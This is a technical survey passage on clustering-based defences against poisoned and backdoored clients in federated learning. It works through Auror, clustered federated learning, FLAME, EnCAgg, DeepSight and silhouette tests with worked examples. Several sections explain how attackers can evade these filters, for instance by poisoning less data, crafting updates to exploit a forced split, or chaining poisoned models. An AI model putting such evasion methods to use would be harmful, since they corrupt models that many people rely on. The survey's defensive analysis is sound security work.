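Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) described Auror, an early defence that uses k-means to split clients in two. Clients train on their own data and send the server gradients with noise added for privacy. During the first ten passes of training, Auror runs k-means with two groups separately on each parameter's gradient. If the two centres are farther apart than a threshold $\alpha$, it keeps that parameter as "indicative"; otherwise it ignores the split. For each indicative parameter, Auror treats the smaller group as suspicious. It excludes a client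 that falls in the suspicious group for more than half of the indicative parameters.

Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 clients who shared either handwritten digits or German traffic signs. Malicious clients filled their training sets with images of one class labelled as another, for example 7s labelled as 8s. With 10% to 30% of clients malicious, Auror found all of them, and accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. The majority vote also kept honest clients from being flagged. In the test with 7s and 8s, two honest clients were placed in the suspicious group, but only for 3 of the 64 indicative parameters.

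Attackers can evade Auror by poisoning less of their data. In a test with 5s labelled as 3s and 20% of clients malicious, Auror caught every attacker when they poisoned 18% of their data and none when they poisoned 14%. At 14%, the attack succeeded 34% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider this too weak to meet the attackers' goal, but a model that misreads a third of its 5s is still unsafe.

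The threshold $\alpha$ is a simple test of whether two clusters exist. In the example rounds, where the centres are 9.5, 6.5 and 5.0 apart, a threshold of 8 would accept only the split in round A, and a threshold of 6 would also accept round B. However, the result depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in round C would put its centres 10 apart, and the split would pass both thresholds. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs, and note that it depends on the distribution of the training data, which a server in federated learning cannot see. They did not test honest clients with deliberately different data.

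### Clustered federated learning and its conditions for a split

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) aims to give groups of clients their own models, not to exclude anyone. This helps when no single model could suit all clients, for instance because half of them would label the same photo differently from the other half. The paper treats attackers as a special case of this conflict.

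Their method relies on what happens when training settles. At that point the clients' gradients average to zero. If there are two kinds of client, with shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the data and average gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, then

$$a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 = 0$$

If one model suits all clients, both gradients are zero. Otherwise they point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, without noise, the cosine similarity is 1 between two clients of the same kind and −1 between two clients of different kinds.

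The server therefore considers a split only if the average update is short, $\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert < \varepsilon_1$, while at least one client's own update is still long, $\max_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert > \varepsilon_2$. It then starts with the most similar pair of clients and keeps joining groups until two remain, which amounts to single linkage on cosine similarity. Finally it checks the result. If $\alpha_{\text{cross}}$ is the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups, the server accepts the split only if

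$$\gamma_{\max} < \sqrt{\frac{1 - \alpha_{\text{cross}}}{2}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the most noise the server expects, measured as the distance between a client's gradient and its group's true gradient, divided by the true gradient's length. If the two most similar clients from different groups have a similarity of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.22, so the server must assume that noise is below 22% to accept the split. After an accepted split, each group trains separately and may split again.

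The condition on update length separates conflicting clients from merely unusual ones. Sattler and colleagues trained a model with two clients, one holding only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. Both clients' updates shrank towards zero because one model can learn all ten digits, so there was no reason to split them. When the two clients held the same digits but one had some labels swapped, the longest update grew.

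In another experiment with 20 clients in four groups, where each group had different labels swapped, about ten rounds of training were enough for a correct split. Each client needed as few as 20 images for digits and about 500 for CIFAR-10. The noise condition is stricter than necessary, because in simulations the clustering was almost always correct even when $\gamma_{\max}$ was above 1, where the formula rejects every split.

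Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek applied the method to attackers in *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning* (2020). Fraunhofer HHI says in its overview *Federated Learning* that the method can "reliably detect byzantine clients", meaning clients that behave arbitrarily or maliciously, and remove them by putting them in a separate cluster.

As a defence, though, the method does nothing until training has nearly settled. In earlier rounds the average update is too long for the server to split the clients, so attackers contribute to the shared model. An attacker can also prolong this phase by sending very long updates, which keep the average update longer than $\varepsilon_1$.

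### What happens when the server splits every round

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested a version without these conditions. In every round the server clusters the updates by cosine distance with average linkage, cuts the tree at two groups and averages the larger one. A second version first shortens any update that is longer than the median length seen so far. The tests used 20 clients, five of them malicious, and the skewed clients had no examples at all of some classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows, where 10% is no better than guessing:

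| Data and attack | Plain averaging | Two-way split | Two-way split after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data, no attack | 80.2% | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Similar data, flipped labels | 69.5% | 75.6% | 63.1% |
| Similar data, honest average times −100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 78.4% |
| Skewed data, no attack | 63.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Skewed data, flipped labels | 51.6% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Skewed data, honest average times −100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 31.2% |

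An unnecessary split barely reduced accuracy when all clients had similar data, because an average over most of them is nearly as good as an average over all. With skewed data it lowered accuracy by about two points, and under label-flipping the split did worse than no defence. Li and colleagues attribute the failures against very long updates to cosine distance, which ignores length. If such an update lands in the larger group in even one round, it can ruin the model.

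They also describe how an attacker who can see the honest updates could exploit the forced split. The attacker first clusters the honest updates alone into two groups and measures the average similarity between them. All malicious clients then send one identical update that is slightly more similar to the larger group than the smaller group is, but otherwise points as far as possible from the honest average. The server merges the attackers with the larger group first and treats the smaller honest group as the outsiders. In round B, an eleventh client with a score of 5.5 would similarly join the six lower clients, and the server would discard the four honest clients with scores of 8 to 10.

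### Separating backdoored clients

*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) tests whether clustering methods can isolate clients with a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 version, 15 clients formed three equal groups. The first group held five of the ten classes and the second held the other five. The third held the same classes as the first, but each image had a small coloured patch, matched to its class, in the corner. A model that learns to rely on the patch will give the wrong answer when someone changes the patch.

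Zhang and colleagues gave every method the correct number of groups, or tuned it to find that number. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping. Sattler and colleagues' method scored 0.46 on a similar test with coloured digits and 0.00 on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 test, the targeted clients' accuracy was 92% on clean images but 40% when the patch was misleading.

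A method also scores 0.00 if it leaves all clients in one group. Training lasted only ten rounds, so clustered federated learning may never have met its conditions for a split. The test is harsh for this method but realistic for a defence, which has to work before the backdoor is in the model.

FlexCFL, which also clusters clients by their updates, has the same problem early in training. On the coloured digits, it misgrouped some clients in the first round but had grouped them all correctly by the end. Its final accuracy averaged only 40% and varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues' own method grouped all clients correctly in both tests. It compares how the model represents the clients' data, but this requires clients to exchange parts of their models and send the server randomly projected features of their data.

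An early mistake can also be permanent. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three clients and a model with one parameter $x$. Client 1 has gradient $x$ and client 2 has $x - 1/2$. Client 3's gradient is either $x$ or $x - 1$ with equal probability, so on average it matches client 2's. Half of the time, however, its gradient at the split puts it in a different group from client 2. Clustered federated learning then continues separately within each group and never compares the two clients again. A server that excludes the smaller group could make the equivalent mistake by permanently banning an honest client because of one noisy update.

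### Attackers of several kinds

A two-way split can isolate only one kind of outlier. If the two attackers in round A score 12 and 40 instead of 12 and 13, the best split isolates the client at 40 and groups the one at 12 with the eight honest clients. Attackers could exploit this by having one client send an extreme update to protect the others. Dmitrienko (2023) lists the detection of multiple backdoors among the open challenges for defences that filter by clustering.

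Auror clusters each parameter separately, so different attacks can show up in different parameters, but its majority vote can miss attackers who pursue different goals. Suppose three groups of attackers flip different labels, and each group shifts a different 20 of the 60 indicative parameters. Every attacker is then in the suspicious group for only a third of the parameters, below the 50% needed for exclusion. Shen and colleagues tested only one pair of labels at a time.

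Using more groups does not solve the problem. With three groups, Ward's rule separates the attackers in round A but also splits the honest clients into {1, 2, 2, 3, 3} and {4, 4, 5}. The server could split repeatedly, as clustered federated learning does, but it would then need a reliable rule for when to stop.

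## Finding a dense majority with DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

Density-based clustering does not require the number of clusters in advance. It finds regions where clients lie close together, makes each region a cluster, and labels clients far from every region as noise. FLAME, the backdoor defence of Nguyen and colleagues, uses density-based clustering to find one dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and rejects the rest.

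### DBSCAN

DBSCAN, which dates from 1996, takes a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of neighbours $m$. A client is a core point if at least $m$ clients, counting itself, lie within $\varepsilon$ of it. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other belong to the same cluster. A client that is not a core point but lies within $\varepsilon$ of one joins that point's cluster at its edge. All other clients are noise points.

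With a radius of 1 and a minimum of 3, the three invented rounds give these results:

| Round | Clusters | Noise points |
|---|---|---|
| A (two attackers) | 1 to 5 (eight clients) | 12 and 13 |
| B (two kinds of honest data) | 1 to 4 (six), 8 to 10 (four) | none |
| C (no groups) | 1 to 10 (ten) | none |

Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not split round C, but its results depend heavily on the settings. At a radius of 0.5, every client in all three rounds is a noise point, and at a radius of 7, each round forms a single cluster that includes the attackers. If the radius stays at 1 and the minimum rises from 3 to 5, the four upper clients in round B become noise, and round C has no cluster.

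A server can't use one DBSCAN radius for all of training, because honest updates get shorter as training goes on. A radius that fits the early rounds would later be wide enough to include attackers' updates.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN, by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, considers every radius at once. The documentation of the Python library hdbscan explains the algorithm in five steps, which are short enough to work through by hand for ten clients.

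The algorithm begins by measuring how crowded each client's surroundings are. The core distance of a client is the radius that takes in its $k$ nearest clients, counting itself. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two clients $a$ and $b$ with their mutual reachability distance:

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

In round A with $k = 3$, every honest client has a core distance of 1. The attacker at 12 has a core distance of 7, because its three nearest clients are itself, the one at 13 and the one at 5. The attacker at 13 has a core distance of 8, so the distance between the two attackers rises from 1 to 8. Distances within crowded regions stay the same, while isolated clients end up farther from all others, so a single stray client is less likely to connect two groups.

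HDBSCAN next builds a tree by merging clients with single linkage on the new distances. In round B the six lower clients join at distance 1, as do the four upper clients, and the two groups join at 4. DBSCAN is equivalent to cutting this tree at one fixed height, except in how it treats clients at the edge of a cluster. HDBSCAN can cut different branches at different heights.

To decide where to cut, it goes down the tree from the top and applies a minimum cluster size. If a split produces two groups that are both large enough, HDBSCAN treats them as new clusters. Otherwise it treats the smaller group as clients that have dropped out of the larger one, which continues. It then scores each cluster by how long its members stay together. With $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, the stability of a cluster is

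$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cluster}} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ is the value at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_p$ the value at which client $p$ leaves it. Suppose the minimum size in round B is 3. The whole set lasts from $\lambda = 0$ until it splits at distance 4, so its stability is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The six lower clients stay together from 0.25 to 1 and score 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and the four upper ones score 4 × 0.75 = 3. Together the two groups score 7.5, more than the whole set, so HDBSCAN returns two clusters.

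One exception to this comparison is that HDBSCAN will not return a single cluster unless the user turns on `allow_single_cluster`, according to hdbscan's *API Reference*. With the default settings, a server therefore cannot use HDBSCAN to determine that all its clients form one group.

### FLAME's majority rule

Nguyen and colleagues use HDBSCAN without needing to know how many groups there are. In each round, the FLAME server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of $n/2 + 1$ for $n$ clients. At most one group can be that large. The server accepts the clients in it and rejects all others, whether they form one group, several, or none.

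This also avoids the weakness of a two-way split, which isolates only one kind of outlier. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, some attackers plant a backdoor and others send random models, and k-means groups the backdoored models with the honest ones. Ordinary HDBSCAN finds three clusters but does not identify the honest one. FLAME keeps the majority cluster and discards the other two.

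Nguyen and colleagues are ambiguous about whether FLAME compares updates or whole models. They write that enlarging an update does not help an attacker, because the angle between updates stays the same. But their algorithm computes the distances between whole models, and enlarging an update can change the angle between those. Suppose the shared model is (100, 0), an honest client's update is (0, 1) and an attacker sends (0, 10). The cosine distance between the two updates is 0. Between the resulting models, (100, 1) and (100, 10), it is 0.004, about 80 times the distance between the honest model and the shared one. FLAME's filter may therefore catch some scaled-up updates, but it may also reject honest clients who have trained for longer.

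### How many honest clients remain

FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients. No split can produce two groups that large, so the only possible cluster is the whole set of clients, which HDBSCAN does not return by default. A test in Debian's source archive checks that HDBSCAN labels every point as noise when the minimum cluster size is one less than the number of points. A server that ran FLAME with the default option would reject every client, so the method needs `allow_single_cluster`.

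With that option on, McInnes's source code accepts only the clients with the highest $\lambda$, meaning the ones that remain together longest as the distance limit tightens. The code in scikit-learn's *_tree.pyx* applies the same rule. FLAME also sets $k = 1$, which makes the mutual reachability distance equal to the plain distance. In effect, the server starts with every client alone and raises the distance limit until some group reaches $n/2 + 1$ members. It accepts that group, together with any client that joins at exactly the same distance, and rejects the rest.

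For ten clients the group needs six members:

| Round | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | eight honest clients (1 to 5) | both attackers |
| B | six honest clients (1 to 4) | four honest clients (8 to 10) |
| C | all ten honest clients | nobody |

The result in round A looks ideal, but in round B the server loses an entire kind of honest data. The results in rounds A and C are good only because the scores are evenly spaced. If the honest client at 5 in round A had scored 5.1, its gap to the next client would be 1.1 instead of 1, and the server would reject that client along with the attackers.

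Real distances almost never tie, so the group usually stops growing soon after it reaches a majority. For example, ten honest clients might have scores of 1, 2.15, 3.1, 3.95, 4.65, 5.25, 5.9, 6.7, 7.6 and 8.7, which are densest in the middle and have no clear gap. The first group of six forms at distance 0.85 and contains the scores from 3.1 to 6.7. The server rejects the other four, a false positive rate of 40% in a round without attackers. With 100 clients, FLAME can reject up to 49 honest ones in such a round.

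FLAME does not need a test for whether two clusters exist, but as a result it discards clients in nearly every round. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues describes the method more favorably, saying that HDBSCAN chooses the most stable of all groups of at least $n/2 + 1$ clients, but the library's code does not do this.

### Clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove models that point in a clearly different direction. They do not expect it to catch every attacker, and rely on two further steps for the rest.

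After filtering, the server shortens long updates. It takes the median length $S_t$ of all updates in the round, including the rejected ones, and scales any accepted update that is longer than $S_t$ down to that length. The median stays within the range of honest lengths as long as honest clients are a majority. The server then averages the accepted updates with equal weight and adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model. The standard deviation of the noise is

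$$\sigma = \lambda_{\text{noise}}\, S_t, \qquad \lambda_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that the output hardly depends on any single record. The factor $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic. At 0.001, the noise changes each parameter of the image model only slightly, but over about 2.7 million parameters it adds up to a vector about 1.6 times as long as the median update.

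Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough noise makes a model free of backdoors, but the proof gives little assurance at the settings they use. Under differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small $\delta$. This limit is tight when $\epsilon$ is near 1. FLAME uses 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text, which are so large that the limit is meaningless. For this reason, and because part of the argument covers only linear models, the case for FLAME rests on its experiments.

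One of them shows how the three steps depend on each other. It used a model that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on normal data:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
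| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough.

### FLAME's main results

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on word prediction with Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 images and network traffic. Most tests used the "constrain-and-scale" attack, in which malicious clients train with a penalty that keeps their models close to normal ones and then enlarge their updates. The CIFAR-10 setup had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

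| Attack and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale, network traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Backdoor divided among clients, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
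| Backdoor on rare inputs, CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Backdoor with limited update length, CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Untargeted poisoning, CIFAR-10 | not applicable | not applicable | 46.7% | 91.3% |

(Predicting the next word in a Reddit post is hard, so 22.7% is the best the model achieves even without an attack.)

FLAME stopped every backdoor, although two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. None of the six other defences did as well on all three datasets. Against Auror, which splits clients with k-means, the constrain-and-scale attack succeeded 100% of the time on every dataset. Taking the median of every parameter removed the backdoors but cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50.1%. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the six defences, so some may have performed below their best.

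The same kinds of step worked much worse when they were not adapted to each round. With k-means, a fixed clipping length and fixed noise, the attack still succeeded 51.9% of the time on CIFAR-10.

Rounds without attackers received much less attention. For each of six device types, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model with only honest clients and counted the extra rounds the defended model needed to reach 99% of its undefended accuracy. The average was 1.67 and the maximum 4, so discarding honest updates did not prevent learning when all clients had the same type of device. The test did not measure how the model performs for a client whose data differ from the majority's.

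Nguyen and colleagues also built a private version, in which two servers compute everything on encrypted shares and neither sees a client's model. HDBSCAN's tree is too slow to build this way, so this version uses DBSCAN and searches for a suitable radius. On CIFAR-10 it rejected every poisoned model, while the ordinary version missed some. But one round with 100 clients and the Reddit model took about six hours.

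### FLAME's "TPR" and "TNR"

The figures for the filter itself are easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" and a "true negative rate", which they define as

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

Here the server rejects $TP$ malicious models and $FP$ honest ones, and accepts $TN$ honest models and $FN$ malicious ones. The true positive rate is usually recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, and the true negative rate is usually $TN/(TN+FP)$, the share of honest models that the server accepts. FLAME's "TPR" is precision, and its "TNR" is the share of accepted models that are honest. The detector from the earlier example of 100 clients, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, would have a "TPR" of 47% and a "TNR" of 98% by FLAME's definitions.

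Against constrain-and-scale, the filter had these scores:

| Data | "TPR" (share of rejected models that were malicious) | "TNR" (share of accepted models that were honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Network traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

FLAME caught every attacker on Reddit, since every model it accepted was honest. The low figure in the first column means that more than three-quarters of the clients it rejected were honest too. If the column were an ordinary rate, the same figure would mean that FLAME missed most attackers.

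If each round had 100 clients, the number of honest clients FLAME rejected can be worked out for two of the datasets. Krum accepts one model and rejects the other 99. On Reddit it accepted a malicious model, and its "TPR" of 9.1% means that nine of the 99 rejected models were also malicious, so there were ten malicious clients in all. If FLAME's ten correct rejections were 22.2% of all its rejections, it rejected 45 clients, including 35 of the 90 honest ones, a false positive rate of 39%. The same calculation for network traffic gives 25 malicious clients and 42 rejections, so FLAME rejected 17 of 75 honest clients, or 23%.

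In another test on network traffic, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and planted between one and eight different backdoors. FLAME's "TPR" was 95.2% and its "TNR" 100%, so it rejected 42 clients, only two of them honest. It also rejected 42 in the test with 25 attackers, where honest clients made up the difference. This is expected under the majority rule, and it suggests that FLAME would reject about 42 honest clients if there were no attackers.

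Nguyen and colleagues also varied the share of attackers from 25% to 60%. The filter worked below 50% and failed above it. With exactly half of the clients malicious, it accepted everyone, because the library's code requires a group to have at least 51 clients. Two groups of 50 are each too small, so the first group to qualify is the merger of both. Nguyen and colleagues report a TNR of 100% for this case, which fits only the usual definition of TNR. Under their own definition, it would be 50%.

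### Unusual data and attackers who fill the gap

To test FLAME on non-IID data, Nguyen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one per class. Each client received a fixed share of its images from its group's class and the rest at random. The constrain-and-scale attack never succeeded at any share. But when the data were very uneven, the filter missed the poisoned models, and the server had to add more noise to cancel their effect. Accuracy was 91.9% when 60% of a client's images came from one class and 91.0% when all of them did.

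The loss was only one point, but it was measured in a round when the model had almost finished training. By then the model had already learned from everyone, so rejecting honest clients did little harm. A server that rejected the same clients from the first round could lose much more, and this test would not detect that loss.

The filter also fails when attackers leave no gap between their models and the honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that some poisoned models lay close to the honest ones and others formed a chain leading away from them. With the filter alone, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The "TPR" was 0% and the "TNR" 33%, meaning the server accepted all 80 malicious models and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. Filtering thus raised the attackers'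 share of the average from 40% to about 67%.

The complete defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept accuracy at 100%, even though the filter performed almost as badly as before ("TPR" 5.7%, "TNR" 33%). Clipping and noise stopped the attack. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a poisoned model close to the honest ones has less effect, so a little noise is enough to cancel it. This is good evidence for FLAME as a whole, but a low attack success rate doesn't show whether the clustering found the right clients.

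### Known honest clients in EnCAgg

A server that already trusts a few clients can use them to set DBSCAN's radius, and does not need an honest majority. In *EnCAgg*, the server reduces the updates to two dimensions, then sorts the distances between all pairs of known honest clients from smallest to largest. It uses the distance 20% of the way up the list as the radius. Four known clients, for example, have six distances, and the radius is the second smallest. The radius adapts to each round and is deliberately small to keep attackers out.

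DBSCAN then runs with a minimum of five neighbours. The cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius counts as honest, however small it is. If DBSCAN labels those two clients as noise, the server uses the cluster whose centre is nearest to them. Attackers could still form a chain, each within one radius of the next, that leads out of the honest cluster. The server therefore keeps only members within three radii of some known honest client.

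The small radius leaves many honest clients outside the cluster, so the server does not discard noise points yet. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and DBSCAN runs again with these points included. A noise point joins the cluster if the artificial points link the two. The server discards the noise points that remain outside and leaves the artificial points out of the average.

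The method could still go wrong if applied directly to the scores in round B. Suppose the server knows that the clients at 1, 3 and 9 are honest. Their pairwise distances are 2, 6 and 8, so the radius is 2, and the honest cluster is the six lower clients. The upper four are noise because none has five neighbours. The server will discard all four, including the known honest client at 9, unless the artificial points fill the gap between 4 and 8.

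In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without an attack, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging. With up to 60% of clients using the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it reached 80.7%, while no competing method exceeded 20.2%. Performance was stable for radii between 10% and 30% of the way up the list and fell for larger radii. On a news recommendation task with 10% of clients malicious, removing the artificial points lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, while skipping the reduction to two dimensions lowered them by 0.7.

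These comparisons do not include FLAME, and *EnCAgg* does not state how many honest clients the server knew. The method allows the server to know up to half of the honest clients, which is four of the eight when 60% of 20 clients are malicious. A server that knew four could average their updates and ignore everyone else's. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much the clustering contributes.

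Clustering in two dimensions also lets a malicious update match an honest one in those dimensions and differ in all the others. EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy when 60% of clients attacked this way, while competing methods reached 70% to 76%. However, the paper's theoretical limit on how far these updates can stray is weak because it grows with the number of parameters.

### Several clusterings and a vote in DeepSight

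FLAME rejects clients for being outside the majority. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) designed *DeepSight* to avoid this, because they assume that honest clients may fall into many groups, some with only one member, such as a person who writes about an unusual subject. DeepSight therefore uses clustering to find clients with similar training data, and a separate test to decide which models are suspicious.

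DeepSight counts the output-layer changes that exceed a threshold to estimate how varied each client's training data were, and uses this estimate to label the client's model benign or suspicious. An attacker who wants a strong backdoor has to train heavily on the backdoor examples, so its training data are less varied than an honest client's.

Several clusterings, based on three kinds of measurement, then determine which models belong together. One measurement compares how the models' predictions have changed, and another how strongly training has moved each neuron of the output layer. Combining the measurements makes evasion harder, because an attacker who imitates honest clients in one respect may still stand out in another.

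The server then makes one decision for each cluster, using the labels of all its members. In round B, the four upper clients would form their own cluster, and if the test wrongly labelled one of them suspicious, the other three labels could correct the error. A client alone in its cluster has no other labels to correct an error. It may also be the most likely to fail the test, because an honest client whose photos show only one or two kinds of object has unvaried data too.

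The test can recognise models trained on heavily poisoned data. As in FLAME, clipping limits the effect of lightly poisoned models, provided that honest clients outnumber the attackers. Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight stops current backdoor attacks with a negligible loss of accuracy. Unlike the majority rule, it can keep a minority group, but each decision depends on a classifier, which attackers who know how it works can try to evade.

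## Testing a two-way split with the silhouette

A server that splits its clients in two every round needs a way to test whether two distinct groups exist. One widely used test is the silhouette, a score from −1 to 1 that compares each client's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Rousseeuw (1987) introduced it in *Silhouettes* to show which objects fit well in their group and which lie between groups.

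### Calculating the silhouette

The calculation needs only the groups and the distances between clients, so it works with any clustering algorithm. For client $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other clients in its own group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the clients in the other group. (With three or more groups, $b(i)$ refers to the nearest of the others.) The client's silhouette is

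$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

A value near 1 means the client is much closer to its own group than to the other. At 0 it is equally far from both, and a negative value suggests the algorithm put it in the wrong group. The score for the whole split is the average over all clients.

The formula is undefined in two cases. A client alone in its group has no $a(i)$, so Rousseeuw sets its silhouette to zero, a choice he admits is arbitrary but considers the most neutral. If all clients are in one group, there is no $b(i)$ and no silhouette, so a server cannot compare the score for two groups with a score for one. It has to set a minimum score and treat the clients as a single group whenever the two-way split scores below it.

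Unlike Auror's threshold on the distance between the two centres, a minimum silhouette does not depend on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the silhouette.

In round A of the earlier example, the honest client with a score of 5 is on average 2.29 away from the other seven honest clients and 7.5 away from the two attackers. Its silhouette is (7.5 − 2.29)/7.5 = 0.70. The table shows one client from each round, followed by the average over all ten:

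| Round | Client | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two attackers) | 5 | 2.29 | 7.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| B (two kinds of honest data) | 4 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| C (no groups, cut between 5 and 6) | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The usual scale for these averages goes back to a 1990 textbook by Kaufman and Rousseeuw. In the version on the teaching site Hyperskill, a score of 0.71 or more indicates a strong structure and 0.51 to 0.70 a reasonable one. Between 0.26 and 0.50 the structure might be artificial, and below that there is none. By this scale, rounds A and B both have a strong structure, and even round C has a reasonable one.

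### Separation and malice

The silhouettes of rounds A and B differ by only about 0.03. A floor that accepted the attackers' round and rejected the one with two kinds of honest data would have to lie between 0.82 and 0.84. There is no reason to expect that floor to work in the next round, because the silhouette measures how well separated two groups are, not why they differ.

Some federated systems use the same score to group honest clients. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) trains a separate model for each group of clients whose data relate inputs to labels in the same way. Each client sends the server the model's average output for each class of its data. The server clusters these outputs and uses the silhouette to choose the number of groups. A high score here means the clients need different models, not that any are malicious.

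A good score for two groups doesn't mean two is the right number. Rousseeuw tested the silhouette on 75 points that form four visible groups. Splitting them into two groups gave a silhouette of 0.58, which is "reasonable" on the usual scale, but splitting them into four gave 0.74. A server that only chooses between one group and two would accept the two-way split.

Conversely, sensible groups can have a low score. Rousseeuw also clustered twelve countries using a political science class's judgments of how much the countries differed. The best result had three groups, one of them Cuba, China, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but the average silhouette was only 0.33.

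### What to expect when there are no groups

The silhouette of 0.56 for round C is ordinary for clients that differ along a single line, because cutting a line in the middle always leaves most clients closer to their own half than to the other. For evenly spaced clients, the average silhouette is about 0.63 when there are very many clients and 0.47 when there are four. A single group of normally distributed scores gives about 0.55 when there are many clients and the cut is in the middle. A server that gives each client one score and sets a silhouette floor of 0.40 will therefore rarely conclude that there is only one group.

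The score also depends on the sizes of the two groups. In round C, the server could cut the line in other places:

| Sizes of the groups in round C | Average silhouette |
|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.38 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.47 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.53 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 |

Ward's rule can cut round C into groups of four and six, so it also passes a floor of 0.40. When the scores have no gap, a split into equal halves has the highest silhouette. This is bad for a detector, because a false alarm with equal halves excludes the largest number of honest clients.

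Splitting a single cloud of clients in two gives a lower silhouette in more dimensions. Suppose many clients form one round cloud, with the same normal spread in every direction, and the server cuts it through the middle. The cut separates the clients in only one direction, while their differences in all the other directions add to both $a$ and $b$. The average silhouette falls from 0.55 in one dimension to about 0.3 in two and about 0.06 in ten. A floor of 0.40 therefore makes much more sense for two statistics than for one, because with one statistic even a single cloud scores above it.

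When updates have many dimensions, the same floor can make the server miss a real attack. In the earlier example of noisy updates, the cosine distance was 0.9 between two honest clients and 1.1 between an honest client and one that reversed its update. If the server separates the two groups perfectly, every client has a silhouette of about (1.1 − 0.9)/1.1 = 0.18. A server with a floor of 0.40 would discard this correct split and average the reversed updates with the rest. Rousseeuw describes the extreme case, in which all clients are equally far apart and every silhouette is zero, however the server groups them.

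Ten random client scores often have a wide gap somewhere, and a clustering algorithm tends to split them there. With hundreds of clients, chance gaps in the middle of the data are much narrower. Small federations of hospitals or banks will therefore get high silhouette scores by chance more often than the large-sample figures suggest.

*An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) calculates a ceiling on the average silhouette for each dataset, and this ceiling is often well below 1. For example, the client at 5 in round C would score highest in a group with only its nearest neighbours, at 4 and 6, where its silhouette would be 0.70. Averaging the highest possible scores of all ten clients gives a ceiling of 0.76, although no actual split reaches it. If the ceiling for a round is below the server's floor, the server will always find one group, even during an attack.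 The server can therefore use a low ceiling as a sign that its test has no power, but a high ceiling doesn't show that there are real groups.

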